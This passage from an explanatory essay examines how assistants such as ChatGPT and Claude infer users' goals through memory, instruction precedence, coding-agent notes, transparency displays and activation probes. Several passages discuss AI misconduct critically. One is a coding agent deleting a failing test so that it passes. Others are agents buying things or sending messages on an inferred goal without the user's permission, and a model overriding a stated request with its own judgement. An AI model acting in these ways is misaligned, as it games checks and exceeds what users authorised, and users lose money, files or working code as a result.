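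Giving saved memories precedence over the chosen personality can let an inferred goal override a stated one. Suppose Leila picks Friendly, and ChatGPT later helps her with a job application and saves "prefers professional answers" without being asked. ChatGPT may then follow the note instead of the personality she chose. The rule works well for memories that people ask ChatGPT to save, since these are usually more specific than a ready-made style, but OpenAI doesn't limit it to those.

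Other combinations have no published order of precedence. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth, formatting and use of emoji. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes these settings as working "alongside" the personality, custom instructions and saved memories, without ranking them. OpenAI's help articles on custom instructions and on memory don't rank one against the other either.

A more general rule appears in the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, the spec ranks instructions in this order:

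1. Rules from OpenAI, which it calls the platform level.
2. Instructions from the developer who built the product.
3. Instructions from the user.
4. Guidelines, which are defaults.
5. Untrusted text, such as the contents of a web page.

Within a level, explicit instructions beat implicit ones, and after that, later instructions beat earlier ones.

The last two rules settle some of Leila's conflicts. If she asks for a detailed explanation today, that request overrides her custom instruction to keep answers short, because both are explicit and the request is more recent. If ChatGPT has only inferred from her chats that she likes detail, the custom instruction should take precedence, even though it is older.

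Ranking explicit instructions above implicit ones works less well for Leila's marathon and her possible ankle injury, because the ranking doesn't tell the model which facts bear on an instruction. Applied literally, it would favour a week of running, since the marathon is explicit and the injury is implicit. But the two don't really conflict as goals. Leila probably still wants to run the marathon, and a sprain would change what she should do about it this week. A good answer would plan around the injury or ask whether she has one.

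It's also unclear where memory belongs in this order. A note that ChatGPT wrote about Leila describes her, but she didn't give it as an instruction. An email in her Gmail account may come from someone else, so it would be dangerous for an assistant to treat its contents as her wishes.

Work, a product from the French developer Mistral AI, plans and carries out tasks. Users can attach a Skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions* specifies that an active Skill takes precedence over custom instructions. If someone's custom instructions ask for informal English and the Skill for writing contracts requires formal English, the contract should come out formal. This order follows the common-sense principle that a specific instruction overrides a general one, and it lets people predict the result.

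A published order of priority only states what the model should do. The model can still fail to recognise that two instructions conflict, or recognise the conflict and apply the wrong rule. Users' instructions also don't always take priority. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, which introduced the feature, said the model could refuse or ignore any custom instructions that led to answers against OpenAI's usage policies.

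### What ChatGPT saved without being asked

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024 and launched it that April. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself", according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). If a user mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. After feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT updated its memories.

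Dash and colleagues provide the best evidence of what this system saved. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, requested a copy of their ChatGPT history under European data protection law, and donated it to the study. The files recorded every update to memory, so they could trace a saved note back to the message that triggered it. All 2,050 notes came from 65 of the 80 donors.

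In 96% of cases, their keyword search found no request to save anything, and only 25 people had ever made such a request. OpenAI has since said that the old system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, which seems inconsistent with those figures. Both could be true if ChatGPT also treated a plain statement such as "I'm vegetarian" as a strong cue. But in its explanation of the setting, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, OpenAI describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". That description looks wrong for most of the notes in this sample.

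About 52% of the notes held what Dash and colleagues call psychological content, though most were less alarming than the term sounds. Desires, including ordinary preferences, appeared in about 38% of all notes. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all notes, or 14% of the psychological ones. One was about the user having felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

About 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories, although OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user asked. This figure is rough, because a language model sorted the memories into types of personal data and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. On psychological content, it agreed with them 93% of the time.

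### How far the notes matched what people said

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history. Their conclusion that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had said overstates this result, because a note can take all its words from the user's history and still misrepresent the user. In the note "User likes Nirvana", for example, the band's name comes from the user's request for similar bands.

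In a second test, a language model compared the meaning of each note with the user's history. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The Nirvana note was among the weakly supported ones. The last two groups total about 185 notes, or nearly three for each person who had any.

These figures may understate ChatGPT's accuracy in some ways and overstate it in others. The judge couldn't see uploaded files, so it marked down notes that ChatGPT had correctly taken from a CV, for instance. But the history it checked included notes that ChatGPT had saved earlier. If ChatGPT had wrongly noted that someone was a teacher, that note could have supported a later one about their pupils. When the judge saw only the message that triggered each note, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5. Some of that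 drop is to be expected, since people often explain themselves over several messages, but the study can't show how much.

Many accurate notes also recorded things that wouldn't stay true or useful for long. In one, ChatGPT wrote that a person was preparing for a particular job interview. In another, it wrote that someone was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject, after they had asked a single question about a quotation. Both were reasonable summaries at the time, but the first would probably be out of date within a few weeks, and the second might describe only a passing interest.

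The wording of a request affects what an assistant can learn from it. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite messages so that they revealed less about the user, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But the original sentence also states a goal that an assistant can use, for example to avoid suggesting a trip to an Amsterdam coffee shop that sells cannabis. An assistant that receives only the general question can't tell whether the user is trying to quit or asking for another reason, such as writing a leaflet.

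The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for all ChatGPT users. They also apply to the older version of memory, which was a list of separate notes. OpenAI has since changed how memory works, so the study doesn't measure the current system's accuracy.

### From a list of notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI's main reason for the change was that saved facts go stale. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of two saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each could have been true when ChatGPT saved it, but the list didn't show how one affected the other. Users had to update the list themselves, and few people keep such a list up to date.

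In April 2025, OpenAI therefore added a background process that it calls *dreaming*. It reads past conversations and builds a description of the user from them, so it can save details that the user never asked it to remember. At first, it supplemented the saved list. Paying users got it first, and free users got a lighter version that June.

OpenAI rebuilt the process in June 2026 and made it the basis of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a trip. The old system might keep "going to Singapore in July" forever, while the new one should change it to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The company also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to roughly a fifth of what it had been. Free users stood to gain most from the update, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The rollout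 began with paying users in the United States and has since reached more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian news report. Users can read and correct a summary of the resulting memory and, where the option is available, return to the old list.

Rewriting memory in the background helps when users forget to withdraw a stated goal, but it can also lose goals they still hold. A saved memory stays the same until the user deletes it, while a synthesised one changes whenever the system reassesses what is useful. This helps with a memory of a trip to Singapore, which goes out of date, but it could be a serious fault if an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again", an example OpenAI uses, were dropped or softened into "has mixed feelings about Stan".

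A user on OpenAI's forum complained of a similar problem in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*. The user had saved detailed rules for professional work, but said ChatGPT now recalled them only partly or not at all. Summarising could plausibly cause this, because a summary keeps the gist and a rule often depends on its exact wording. However, one complaint can't show how common the problem is, and the user may have been wrong about the cause. OpenAI advises anyone using the two separate settings to save whatever ChatGPT should always remember. In the new system, custom instructions are probably the safest place for such a rule, since only the user writes or changes them.

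Background inference can also turn a temporary interest into a fact about someone. Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, another Austrian report, relays two examples from the technology magazine t3n. ChatGPT's memory may record someone who spends a week looking up repair guides as a keen handyman, and someone who searches for places near a holiday destination as a resident. These are the same kind of mistake as the Nirvana note, but they are harder to trace when the inference draws on many chats, because there may be no single obvious message behind it.

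### What OpenAI tests memory for

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. The company compared the saved list from 2024, the list combined with the first version of dreaming from 2025, and the rebuilt version of dreaming on its own from 2026. It reports that the new system does better on all three aims.

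In the test of the first aim, the model must answer a question that depends on an earlier fact, and it scores well if it uses the right facts correctly. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long explanation of compatibility. With memory of the camera, the housing and two kinds of flash, it recommends a particular part.

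The second aim covers both stated and unstated preferences. OpenAI distinguishes instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences. Its example of an implicit preference is that a person who says they live near San Francisco probably wants local suggestions. This small inference is usually good, but it still relies on a fact about the person to guess what they want, and it fails when they are planning a holiday.

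The third aim is to keep memory current as time passes. For example, a person asks for dinner suggestions while visiting Singapore and later, back home in California, asks for a takeaway that is still open. A system with a stale memory suggests places in Singapore, where it is five in the morning. The updated system suggests restaurants near the person's home.

All three aims matter, but the examples mostly concern cases where remembering helps. A test that rewards a model for using personal facts also needs to include questions where it should leave them out. For instance, a vegetarian might ask for a barbecue menu for the birthday of her father, who eats meat. A model that had learned to apply her diet to every question about food would do well on her own meals but wrongly suggest a vegetarian menu for him. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether its tests include such cases.

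In one of OpenAI's sample answers, ChatGPT handles this risk quite well. A user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT first lists the constraints it has remembered, such as an interest in wildlife photography and a strong need for air conditioning. It then gives a low ranking to the city's hawker centres (large halls of food stalls) because the user dislikes cramped seating. Without memory, ChatGPT had recommended several of them. If the dislike came from one bad lunch, the user could miss some of the best food in Singapore. But because ChatGPT gives the reason, the user can say that hawker centres are fine. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT explains itself this clearly.

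### What developers' rules say about unstated intentions

Memory supplies facts about a person, but a model also has to decide how far to go beyond the person's words. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, have published documents on this.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to help by "working to understand the user's goals" and clarifying assumptions and uncertain details, rather than steering users with an agenda. In Leila's case, the model should realise that the week's exercise is meant to prepare her for a marathon. It shouldn't decide that marathons are bad for her and quietly plan something else.

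According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec Evolves Into Comprehensive Framework for AI Behavior* (2026), a secondhand summary, users can shift tone and style implicitly, but only an explicit instruction can change the default of truthfulness. For example, ChatGPT may give a relaxed answer to someone who writes in slang, but it shouldn't invent good news about a business plan because the user seems to want it. The user could still openly ask it to play a flattering investor. This division seems sensible because readers can easily notice a wrong guess about tone but often miss a false statement.

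Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It defines helpfulness as richer than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It asks Claude to care about people's deep interests and intentions, and to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

Those two requests can conflict. Someone who asks for a harsh diet plan may have a deeper interest in being healthy, and an assistant could use that interest to justify giving them a gentler one. That would overrule a stated goal with an inferred one. Respecting the person's right to decide suggests that the assistant should instead say plainly that it's worried and why, then help with a safe version. Both documents leave the model to judge how to balance the two requests.

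Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. It says that rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but that they don't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. In the example of the marathon and the ankle, strictly ranking explicit goals above implicit ones gave the wrong answer. But Anthropic accepts that clear rules make most sense where mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. It also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

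Relying on the model's judgement makes strange answers harder for users to explain. When a product follows a fixed order, the user can work out which layer caused the answer. But a model that weighs everything afresh each time may follow an instruction one day and override it the next, even when all the instructions are the same, and the user has no rule to check the result against.

### Instruction files and an agent's own notes

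Coding agents face the same choice between written rules and inferred habits, though they usually work with more text. A developer can keep instructions in a project file, such as "run the tests before you finish" or "don't change the database without asking". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and several other agents read one called AGENTS.md. Some agents also keep their own notes on what they learn from a project or from the developer's corrections.

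Instruction files and an agent's own notes may sit side by side and look alike, but they are different kinds of evidence. Everything in an instruction file is a stated goal, because someone wrote it to direct the agent. An agent's own note is an inference, even if it quotes the developer. Suppose Sam is late for a meeting and types "skip the tests this time". If the agent records "Sam prefers to skip the tests", it repeats the Nirvana mistake, which here could lead to broken software.

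Like saved memories, instruction files go stale as a project changes. They also often belong to a whole team, so the person giving the agent a task may not have written the instructions or know about all of them. The goals stated in the file are then someone else's. A conflict between the file and Sam's request may be a conflict between Sam and his manager, and Sam's request doesn't take priority just because it is more recent.

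An agent's notes are more likely to stay current, since the agent can revise them as it works. They also include things people don't think to write down, such as that one test always fails on Sam's laptop. It seems best to let the notes inform how the agent works and let the instruction file limit what it does. If the agent notices that Sam has skipped the tests five times, it can suggest changing the rule in the file, but it shouldn't act as if its own note had already changed the rule.

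Developers can also write down when the agent should ask the user. OpenAI suggests "Ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear" as a custom instruction for ChatGPT, and the same sentence would work in a project's instruction file. But it leaves the model to decide what counts as unclear, so a wrongly confident agent won't ask. "Ask before deleting any file" is narrower but much easier to follow, because it depends on the agent's next action, not its confidence.

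### When a guess becomes an action

A wrong inference usually does more harm when a system acts on it than when it only gives an answer. For example, the diver had two kinds of flash, and ChatGPT found that probably no single part would give automatic control of both. It guessed from the diver's interest in close-up photography which flash mattered more, recommended a part for that one, and explained the problem. If the guess was wrong, the diver could buy the other part instead. An agent with access to a credit card might have made the same guess and ordered the wrong part.

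When an assistant only gives answers, the user can catch a wrong guess about what they want before it has any effect. Suppose the assistant misreads one request in ten. If rejecting a bad answer takes two minutes, the user loses an average of 12 seconds per request. If the system acts instead, and undoing a bad action takes two hours, the user loses an average of 12 minutes per request, 60 times as much, even though the system is just as accurate. Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking should therefore be higher for an agent than for an assistant that only talks.

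Agents also make many guesses in a row. Someone who asks for a new booking page may not specify the layout, the time zone, how to handle cancellations or a dozen other details. If an agent makes 20 independent guesses, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In practice the guesses aren't independent, because each builds on the ones before. If the agent wrongly assumes at the start that all the customers live in one country, it may get the time zones, currency and postcodes wrong, yet the finished page will look consistent. A reviewer looking at hundreds of lines of working code may not notice the original assumption.

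Some actions can't be undone. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file if the project keeps a history, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. Actions like that also affect people who never stated any goal to the system. OpenAI recognises the problem in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it discusses how agents have to fill in details that instructions leave open and control the real-world side effects of their actions.

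An agent can reasonably use an inferred goal to choose between actions the user has already allowed. If Leila asks an agent to book a gym class, it can use her past bookings to pick the evening one. An inferred goal is a much weaker basis for permission. Leila's bookings might suggest that she would like an annual membership, but that doesn't authorise the agent to buy one. Likewise, if Sam explicitly tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass, the agent could infer that Sam wants the error message gone, and delete the test. That inference isn't absurd, but Sam almost certainly wanted working code.

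Fixed rules are therefore more useful for actions than for answers, even for a company that prefers judgement elsewhere. A model can use what it has inferred about Leila to decide how warmly to write or which exercises to suggest, and she can object if it gets them wrong. Before it spends her money, deletes her files or writes to someone in her name, it should have a statement from her that covers the action.

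## What an interface must show about an inferred goal

Suppose ChatGPT guesses that Leila has sprained her ankle and gives her a bad exercise plan as a result. She can object to the plan as soon as she reads it, but she has to know about the guess to object to that too. She may also want to know where the guess came from, what other information ChatGPT has about her, and whether any of it affected the plan. Products show people this information in several ways, most of which leave out at least one part of it.

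### Testing a display

A simple test of whether entries are *legible* is to ask people to mark their own as "true", "false" or "can't tell". The share marked "true" or "false" measures legibility. A false entry can be legible, since a man with no children can easily reject "father of two". Guo and colleagues use a slightly different measure on Instagram, the share of entries that users rate as accurate (about 88.5%). A vague entry can score well on that measure because it's hard to call false. Asking people to name a video that the entry would rule out should reveal the vagueness.

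To check *provenance*, a tester can open the message or video that the display cites for an entry and see whether it supports the entry. It's harder to check whether the system used that message or video to infer the entry. Meta's system, for example, looks for supporting actions only after a language model has proposed an interest, so something else in the history may have prompted the proposal.

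*Coverage* is the share of the information the system acts on that the interface displays. The company can measure it by listing everything its software reads and comparing the list with what the interface shows. An outsider can only look for gaps, for example by asking an assistant about knee braces in several chats and seeing whether its later answers change while the display stays the same. Finding such a gap proves that coverage is incomplete, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is complete, because the tester may not have tried the right thing.

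An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if it names what changed the output. To test this, a tester removes the named factor, keeps everything else the same and runs the system again, several times if its answers vary by chance. If 18 of 20 exercise plans include a long run when ChatGPT has the marathon note, and 17 of 20 do without it, the note made little or no difference. But the test can miss a factor that appears in more than one place. If Leila also mentioned the marathon in last week's chat, removing either the note or the chat might change nothing even though the marathon shaped every plan, so the tester would have to remove both to see its effect.

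### The right facts and the wrong reason

Nadia's recipe app stores that she is vegetarian, likes Thai food, and has half an hour to cook. It shows her all three facts, each with a link to the message where she said it, and uses nothing else about her. One evening it recommends a tofu curry with the label "Because you like Thai food".

The label can be wrong even though the display is legible, shows where its information came from and covers everything the app uses. Suppose the curry stays at the top of the list when the app's developers delete "likes Thai food", but a chicken dish replaces it when they delete "vegetarian". The app chose the curry because it has no meat. The label "likes Thai food" fits the curry but doesn't explain why the app chose it.

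This matters when Nadia gets tired of curry. She will probably delete the entry on the label and get the same curry the next day.

### What the advertising studies found

Researchers found gaps like these in advertising well before chat assistants had memory. Google's Ad Settings page let people see and edit some of what the company had inferred about them. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) introduced AdFisher, a tool that runs automated browsers as test users, randomly assigns them to groups, and compares the ads and settings each group receives.

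In one experiment, a group of browsers visited websites about substance abuse and then saw ads for a rehabilitation centre. A control group that hadn't visited those websites never saw the ads. The first group's Google Ad Settings page didn't change. Google may not have inferred an interest in rehabilitation, because advertisers can pay to reach people who have already visited their sites. Either way, the page didn't show that the browsing had affected the ads.

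The entries that did appear on the page affected the ads. Removing interests changed which ads were shown, and so did changing the gender. Browsers set to male saw ads for a coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times, and those set to female saw them 318 times. So Ad Settings did well on causal faithfulness and badly on coverage. The researchers didn't claim that the poor coverage or the gender difference was widespread.

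Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" notices had a different weakness. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou et al., 2018) concluded that they were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. The researchers asked a few dozen volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. They then bought ads aimed at those volunteers and compared the explanations with the targeting criteria they had used. Facebook showed at most one of the attributes they had chosen, and seemed to favour common ones. If an advertiser targeted adults interested in bankruptcy, for example, the notice might mention only that the person was an adult.

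Language models have since made explanations more fluent, but that doesn't make the gaps easier to spot. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 user studies in which people found explanations written by language models plausible and useful but often couldn't tell when the model had made them up. Companies have become more open about what they leave out. Guo and colleagues say they don't claim to make the recommender's whole internal state visible, and OpenAI gives similar warnings about ChatGPT's memory.

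### Profiles written in ordinary language

In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski and colleagues (2022) argued that systems should describe users in ordinary sentences instead of unreadable numbers. According to *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such profiles are expected to be more transparent, to let users review and change what the system inferred, and to adjust more quickly when someone's tastes shift sharply.

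If a recommender uses only a written profile, that profile covers everything the system has stored about the person. Instagram's recommender also uses a numerical record of behaviour, so its list covers only part of what the system has stored.

Even a recommender that reads only text can make guesses about a user that aren't written down anywhere. A language model told that someone "reads detective novels in Italian" might assume that the person is older or well educated and recommend accordingly. This is one reason researchers try to read such guesses from a model's internal states.

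A profile written in sentences can still be false. Fostiropoulos and colleagues describe an earlier system that trains a language model to write whatever profiles produce the most accurate recommendations. After that training, the model could write false sentences if they made the recommendations more accurate.

### Checking an interest against the evidence

GISTBench is a test of whether a person's history supports the interests that a language model attributes to them. The model reads a list of videos that someone watched, liked or skipped, writes down interests, and cites videos as evidence for each. A second language model discards irrelevant citations. A program then counts the rest, and an interest needs at least one of the following:

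- two deliberate positive actions, such as likes or saves
- three long viewings
- one deliberate action and two long viewings

It also fails if the person skipped more than three of the cited videos or disliked more than two. This check is easy to avoid, because a model can leave skipped cooking videos out of its citations and still list cooking as one of the person's interests.

Eleven models were tested on histories that Meta made by pooling, shuffling and sampling the activity of real people with similar interests. Precision is the share of a model's named interest categories that passed. Recall is the share of the verified categories, combined across all the models, that a given model found. The table shows five of the results.

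| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 12.9% |

Precision was higher than recall for every model, so Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the main problem is missing interests rather than invented ones. That seems generous, since about a third of GPT-5's categories and half of Claude's lacked enough evidence, and a user would have to find and reject each of them. The recall figures also depend on which models took part. In an analysis of seven models, 41.4% of the verified categories were each found by only one model, so adding another model could easily lower the recall of all seven.

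Fostiropoulos and colleagues also compared the scores with the interests 593 real users reported. The two methods ranked eight models in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.67, but their results differed for some models. Qwen3-VL-235B found 66.1% of the interests people reported, more than any other model, but only 25% of its categories passed the evidence test.

GISTBench therefore checks whether the evidence supports an entry, which is one part of provenance. Fostiropoulos and colleagues compare their measure to faithfulness, but they mean faithfulness to the person's history. The benchmark contains no recommender, so it can't test whether an interest affected what anyone saw.

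### How the main displays compare

The table gives a rough assessment of each display as products usually build it. A better design could improve most of the ratings.

| Display | Legibility | Provenance | Coverage | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of interests | Good if the entries are specific | Usually missing | Partial | Not addressed, because the list doesn't explain particular items |
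| Label on a recommended item | Good | Usually missing | One factor | Doubtful without a test |
| "Why am I seeing this?" notice | Good | Sometimes a general type of data | Low | Often a real factor, but perhaps a minor one |
| Sources under an answer | Good if the user can open them | The best of the five | Partial | Unproven for each source |
| Asking the assistant | Good | Needs checking | Unknown | Weak |

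Labels that explain why a video was recommended are especially easy to get wrong. The ordinary recommender often finds a pottery video without any help from the user's request, so Meta's software records where each video came from separately from which interest it matches. If Instagram labelled every matching video "Because you asked for pottery", the label would sometimes give the wrong reason, even though the video was about pottery.

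A panel of sources is more useful because the user can open the original message and judge it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports an example from Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI, who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded. The nurse could assess the reason as well as the recommendation, and she agreed.

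People can ask the assistant what it remembers and then ask follow-up questions. But the model generates the reply, so it can leave things out or add things that aren't in memory. Asking again in a new chat, with different wording, is an easy way to find inconsistencies.

"Why did you suggest this?" is even harder to answer, because the model usually has no log of how it produced the earlier answer. It has to construct a likely reason from the conversation and any notes it can see. It could tell Nadia that she got the curry because she likes Thai food, an explanation that, like the one on the label, was produced because it sounds right.

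### ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources panel

ChatGPT has a memory summary, which describes what it may use to personalise answers, and a Sources panel, which can appear below an answer. OpenAI's help page describes the summary as a high-level view that can omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The Sources panel can list a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email, but may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

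These warnings limit what Leila, or anyone auditing ChatGPT on her behalf, can conclude.

| What Leila sees | What she can conclude | What she can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The summary mentions her ankle | ChatGPT may use the injury in its answers | The injury affected this week's plan |
| The summary doesn't mention her ankle | The summary leaves it out | ChatGPT doesn't have it |
| Sources lists the marathon note | OpenAI's software treats the note as having contributed | The plan would have been different without it |
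| Sources doesn't list the chat about sprains | The panel leaves it out | The chat played no part |
| No Sources panel appears | Almost nothing | ChatGPT didn't personalise the answer |

Both displays are therefore much better at showing that ChatGPT has a piece of information than at showing that it doesn't. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to be sure that ChatGPT isn't using a particular fact. The help page also doesn't explain how ChatGPT selects the sources it lists, so an auditor can't tell whether the panel includes everything the software retrieved or only what it later classified as relevant.

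The older list of saved memories is easier to audit because an auditor can check each memory separately and, on some plans, see a version history.

Leila can run her own experiment with temporary chats. Before starting one, she can choose whether it uses her existing memories and custom instructions. Temporary chats don't create or update memories, so one trial doesn't affect the next. She could send the same request in 20 personalised chats and 20 unpersonalised ones. Suppose 15 of the personalised plans begin with several days of rest, compared with 2 of the others. Something in her memories or custom instructions is almost certainly causing the difference. If Sources under her original plan listed only the marathon note, it probably left out the information that led to the rest days.

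The experiment can't identify that factor, because the unpersonalised setting turns off memories, custom instructions and plugins together. To isolate the ankle's effect, she would have to remove mentions of it from the summary, any saved memory, the original chat and any connected source, and then wait, since OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through the system. Even in an unpersonalised chat, ChatGPT may use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

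Outside researchers who collect shared conversations also can't see the memory sources behind the answers, because ChatGPT removes those sources when someone shares a conversation through a link. These researchers have to ask users for screenshots or watch them use their own accounts.

### What people made of fuller displays

Sun and colleagues tested a written profile with real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They gave 1,775 active users access to a page with three short summaries of their tastes: films they had enjoyed recently, films they had enjoyed over the long term, and films they disliked. A language model wrote the summaries from each person's ratings and from tags that other users had attached to the films. People could edit the text at any time.

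Over eight weeks, 216 people (12%) edited a summary at least once. They kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about films they had long enjoyed, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about films they disliked. One summary said that films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore were "generally not favored". The three share a first name but little else, and the user kept only Moore in the sentence.

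Three researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the groups of tags behind them and judged 98% factually consistent. But many users felt the summaries misrepresented them. One explained that they rated films they had watched with other people, so the ratings didn't reflect their own taste.

The MovieLens profile also had no effect on recommendations. The researchers used people's edits only in later versions of the summary. The 26 editors who completed the survey afterwards reported little improvement in their understanding of their recommendations. A large reported improvement would have been worrying, because the summary played no part in producing those recommendations.

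People who made one edit to their profile viewed 226% more films than those who made none, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity. But the study had no control group, and people who are about to watch a lot of films may be more likely to edit a profile. Sun and colleagues also suggest that an imperfect summary can be useful because correcting it makes people think about their tastes. Four users' before-and-after descriptions of themselves give this some support, though one became less detailed.

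Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, tested a more elaborate display with 19 people. Their clickable mock-up of TikTok had sliders for how much each type of data should count, an icon on each video that revealed the main type of data behind it, and a "data diary" that linked people's actions to changes in what the feed recommended. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the transparency of the systems they normally used at 2.95 and the mock-up's at 4.63. For control, the ratings were 2.77 and 4.51.

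Those increases are large, but the mock-up had no working recommender, so participants were judging whether the display looked informative. Their ratings are useful evidence about what people want to see, but a company could get the same ratings with icons unrelated to why a video appeared. Some participants realised this and said their trust would depend on how well the system worked in practice.

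### Too much to read, or too much to know

A common objection to fuller disclosure is that it overwhelms people. Some participants in Wu and colleagues' study thought checking an icon on every video would be a nuisance, and others worried about technical terms and too many settings. Most people open a feed to watch videos, and an interface that makes them study how the system reasons first doesn't serve its main purpose.

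Another objection is that disclosure unsettles people. Axios observes that it can be disturbing when a chatbot brings up past conversations, and in 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described ChatGPT's use of chat history as effectively "collecting a dossier". Five participants in Wu and colleagues' study felt watched or became wary when they saw the data diary. Records that participants couldn't change also frustrated them, and one participant said such records could increase the feeling of surveillance.

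The usual way to avoid overload is to show a little at first and give more detail on request. Seven participants suggested this themselves, with simple controls for everyone and advanced settings for those who want them. This works fairly well, but few people ask for more. Most students in the Tutor3 field trial never explored the adaptation, so designers can't treat the most important fact as disclosed if users have to go looking for it.

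Giving detail only on request does less to reduce unease. Someone who learns that an app has inferred an illness may be just as upset after three taps as after one. But the discomfort comes at least partly from what the company knows, and hiding the entry doesn't change that. One participant who found the disclosures frightening said he would still "rather not be in the dark". Designers have good reason to keep sensitive entries off the first screen, where a colleague might see them, but much less reason to leave them out altogether. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail "unsuitable" for the memory summary. If details about health or relationships count as unsuitable, the summary may omit the inferences people would most want to check.

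A sensible first layer would be short and appear where the inference affects the output. Leila's plan could begin, "I've kept the first three days easy because you asked about a sprained ankle," with a link to that chat. She could read that in a few seconds and reply that the sprained ankle was her son's.

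## Reading a language model's picture of its user from its internal states

An assistant can use facts from saved notes, such as a user's sprained ankle, but it also acts on guesses that no note records. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower, then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar and gets an answer in euros. If the person had mentioned Shibuya Crossing instead, the assistant would have assumed they were Japanese.

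Asking a model what it has assumed about its user is a poor way to find out. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who mentioned food, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to a particular group, without naming the group. When these users asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", three models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Yet when one such user then asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

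Researchers therefore try to read these assumptions from the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while it processes text.

### The first dashboard

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues presented an early demonstration in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations anyone can inspect, and focused on four personal attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

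They first needed conversations in which they knew who the user was supposed to be, so they had language models write them, for example a chat with an older person. At the end of each conversation they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. They then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to predict the attribute from the activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the general form:

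p = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the activation, W holds one row of weights for each category, and b is a fixed adjustment to each score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The same weights can change the assumption. To make the model treat the user as older, the researchers take the row of weights for "older", multiply it by a strength N, and add it to the activation at several stages of the calculation:

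h′ = h + N × w(older)

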